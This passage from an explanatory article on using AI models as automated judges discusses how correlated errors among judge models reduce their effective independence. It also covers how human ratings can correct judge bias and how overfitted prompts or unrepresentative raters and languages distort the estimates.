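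In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured correlations between judges' errors on pairs of answers with a known preferred answer. Ten judges based on five small open models were worth about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each was far more accurate than the small models on general questions. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4 independent judges. On safety questions, the correlation was 0.60 and their average accuracy fell from 92% to 71%. Their majority vote was slightly less accurate than that average, at 68%.

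Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the reference labels, since a wrong label makes every correct judge count as wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used a more reliable reference, in which 100 people had labelled each item. Nine models from seven families judged how two sentences relate logically, and together they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine contradicted the human majority on 51 of 1,000 items, and the panel was no more accurate than its best member.

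A more varied panel of judges helps somewhat. Hossain and colleagues raised the accuracy of the panel's majority vote on safety questions to 71% by combining leading models with small open ones. In simulations, Maia Polo and colleagues' method recovered human preferences even when the judges shared a bias, unless the judges were near-copies of one another and also poorly matched to people. Leading judges are highly correlated with one another, so that exception is a real concern.

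A shared bias does little harm if the human sample measures it. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a new writing style truly improved feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but made it shorter. An automated judge that favoured longer feedback scored the change at −0.08 points. People then rated the feedback on 15 of the 60 transcripts in both styles, and using their ratings to correct the judge's estimate gave a gain of 1.43 points, with an interval of 0.53 to 2.32. This correction did not require anyone to identify length as the cause of the bias.

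### Prompts and people outside the human sample

Developers often adjust a judge's instructions until its scores match their raters' scores. The judge may then reproduce the quirks of those few raters. If the developer also uses the same ratings to correct the judge's scores, the judge's errors will look smaller than they are. In the extreme case, a judge that reproduced all 60 of the raters' averages would appear to have no error, and the analyst would report a standard error of about 0.02.

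Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that the judge is independent of the data used to correct it. A developer can meet this assumption by adjusting the judge on one set of ratings and correcting it with another. Using new raters for the second set also prevents the first raters' tastes from influencing the result twice. Dev and colleagues give another reason to adjust the judge sparingly, since automatic methods for improving a judge's instructions often fitted them too closely to the practice data and did worse than a plain rubric.

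Separate ratings don't help with kinds of prompts that nobody rated. Suppose half of the prompts are in English and half in Arabic, but people rate only English answers. If the judge overstates the gain by 0.17 points in English and by 0.47 in Arabic, its average error is 0.32. Subtracting the English error of 0.17 leaves the estimated gain 0.15 points too high, and the confidence interval doesn't reflect this error. The method can adjust for some known differences between the rated prompts and the rest, such as a smaller share of Arabic among the rated answers, but only if people rated some Arabic answers.

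The same applies to raters. In the earlier example, younger people saw a gain of 0.50 points and older people saw none. If only younger people rate the calibration set, the correction will bring the judge's average closer to 0.50, although the correct average for an evenly split population is 0.25. A developer could instruct a judge to answer as an older person would, but would need ratings from older people to check its accuracy.
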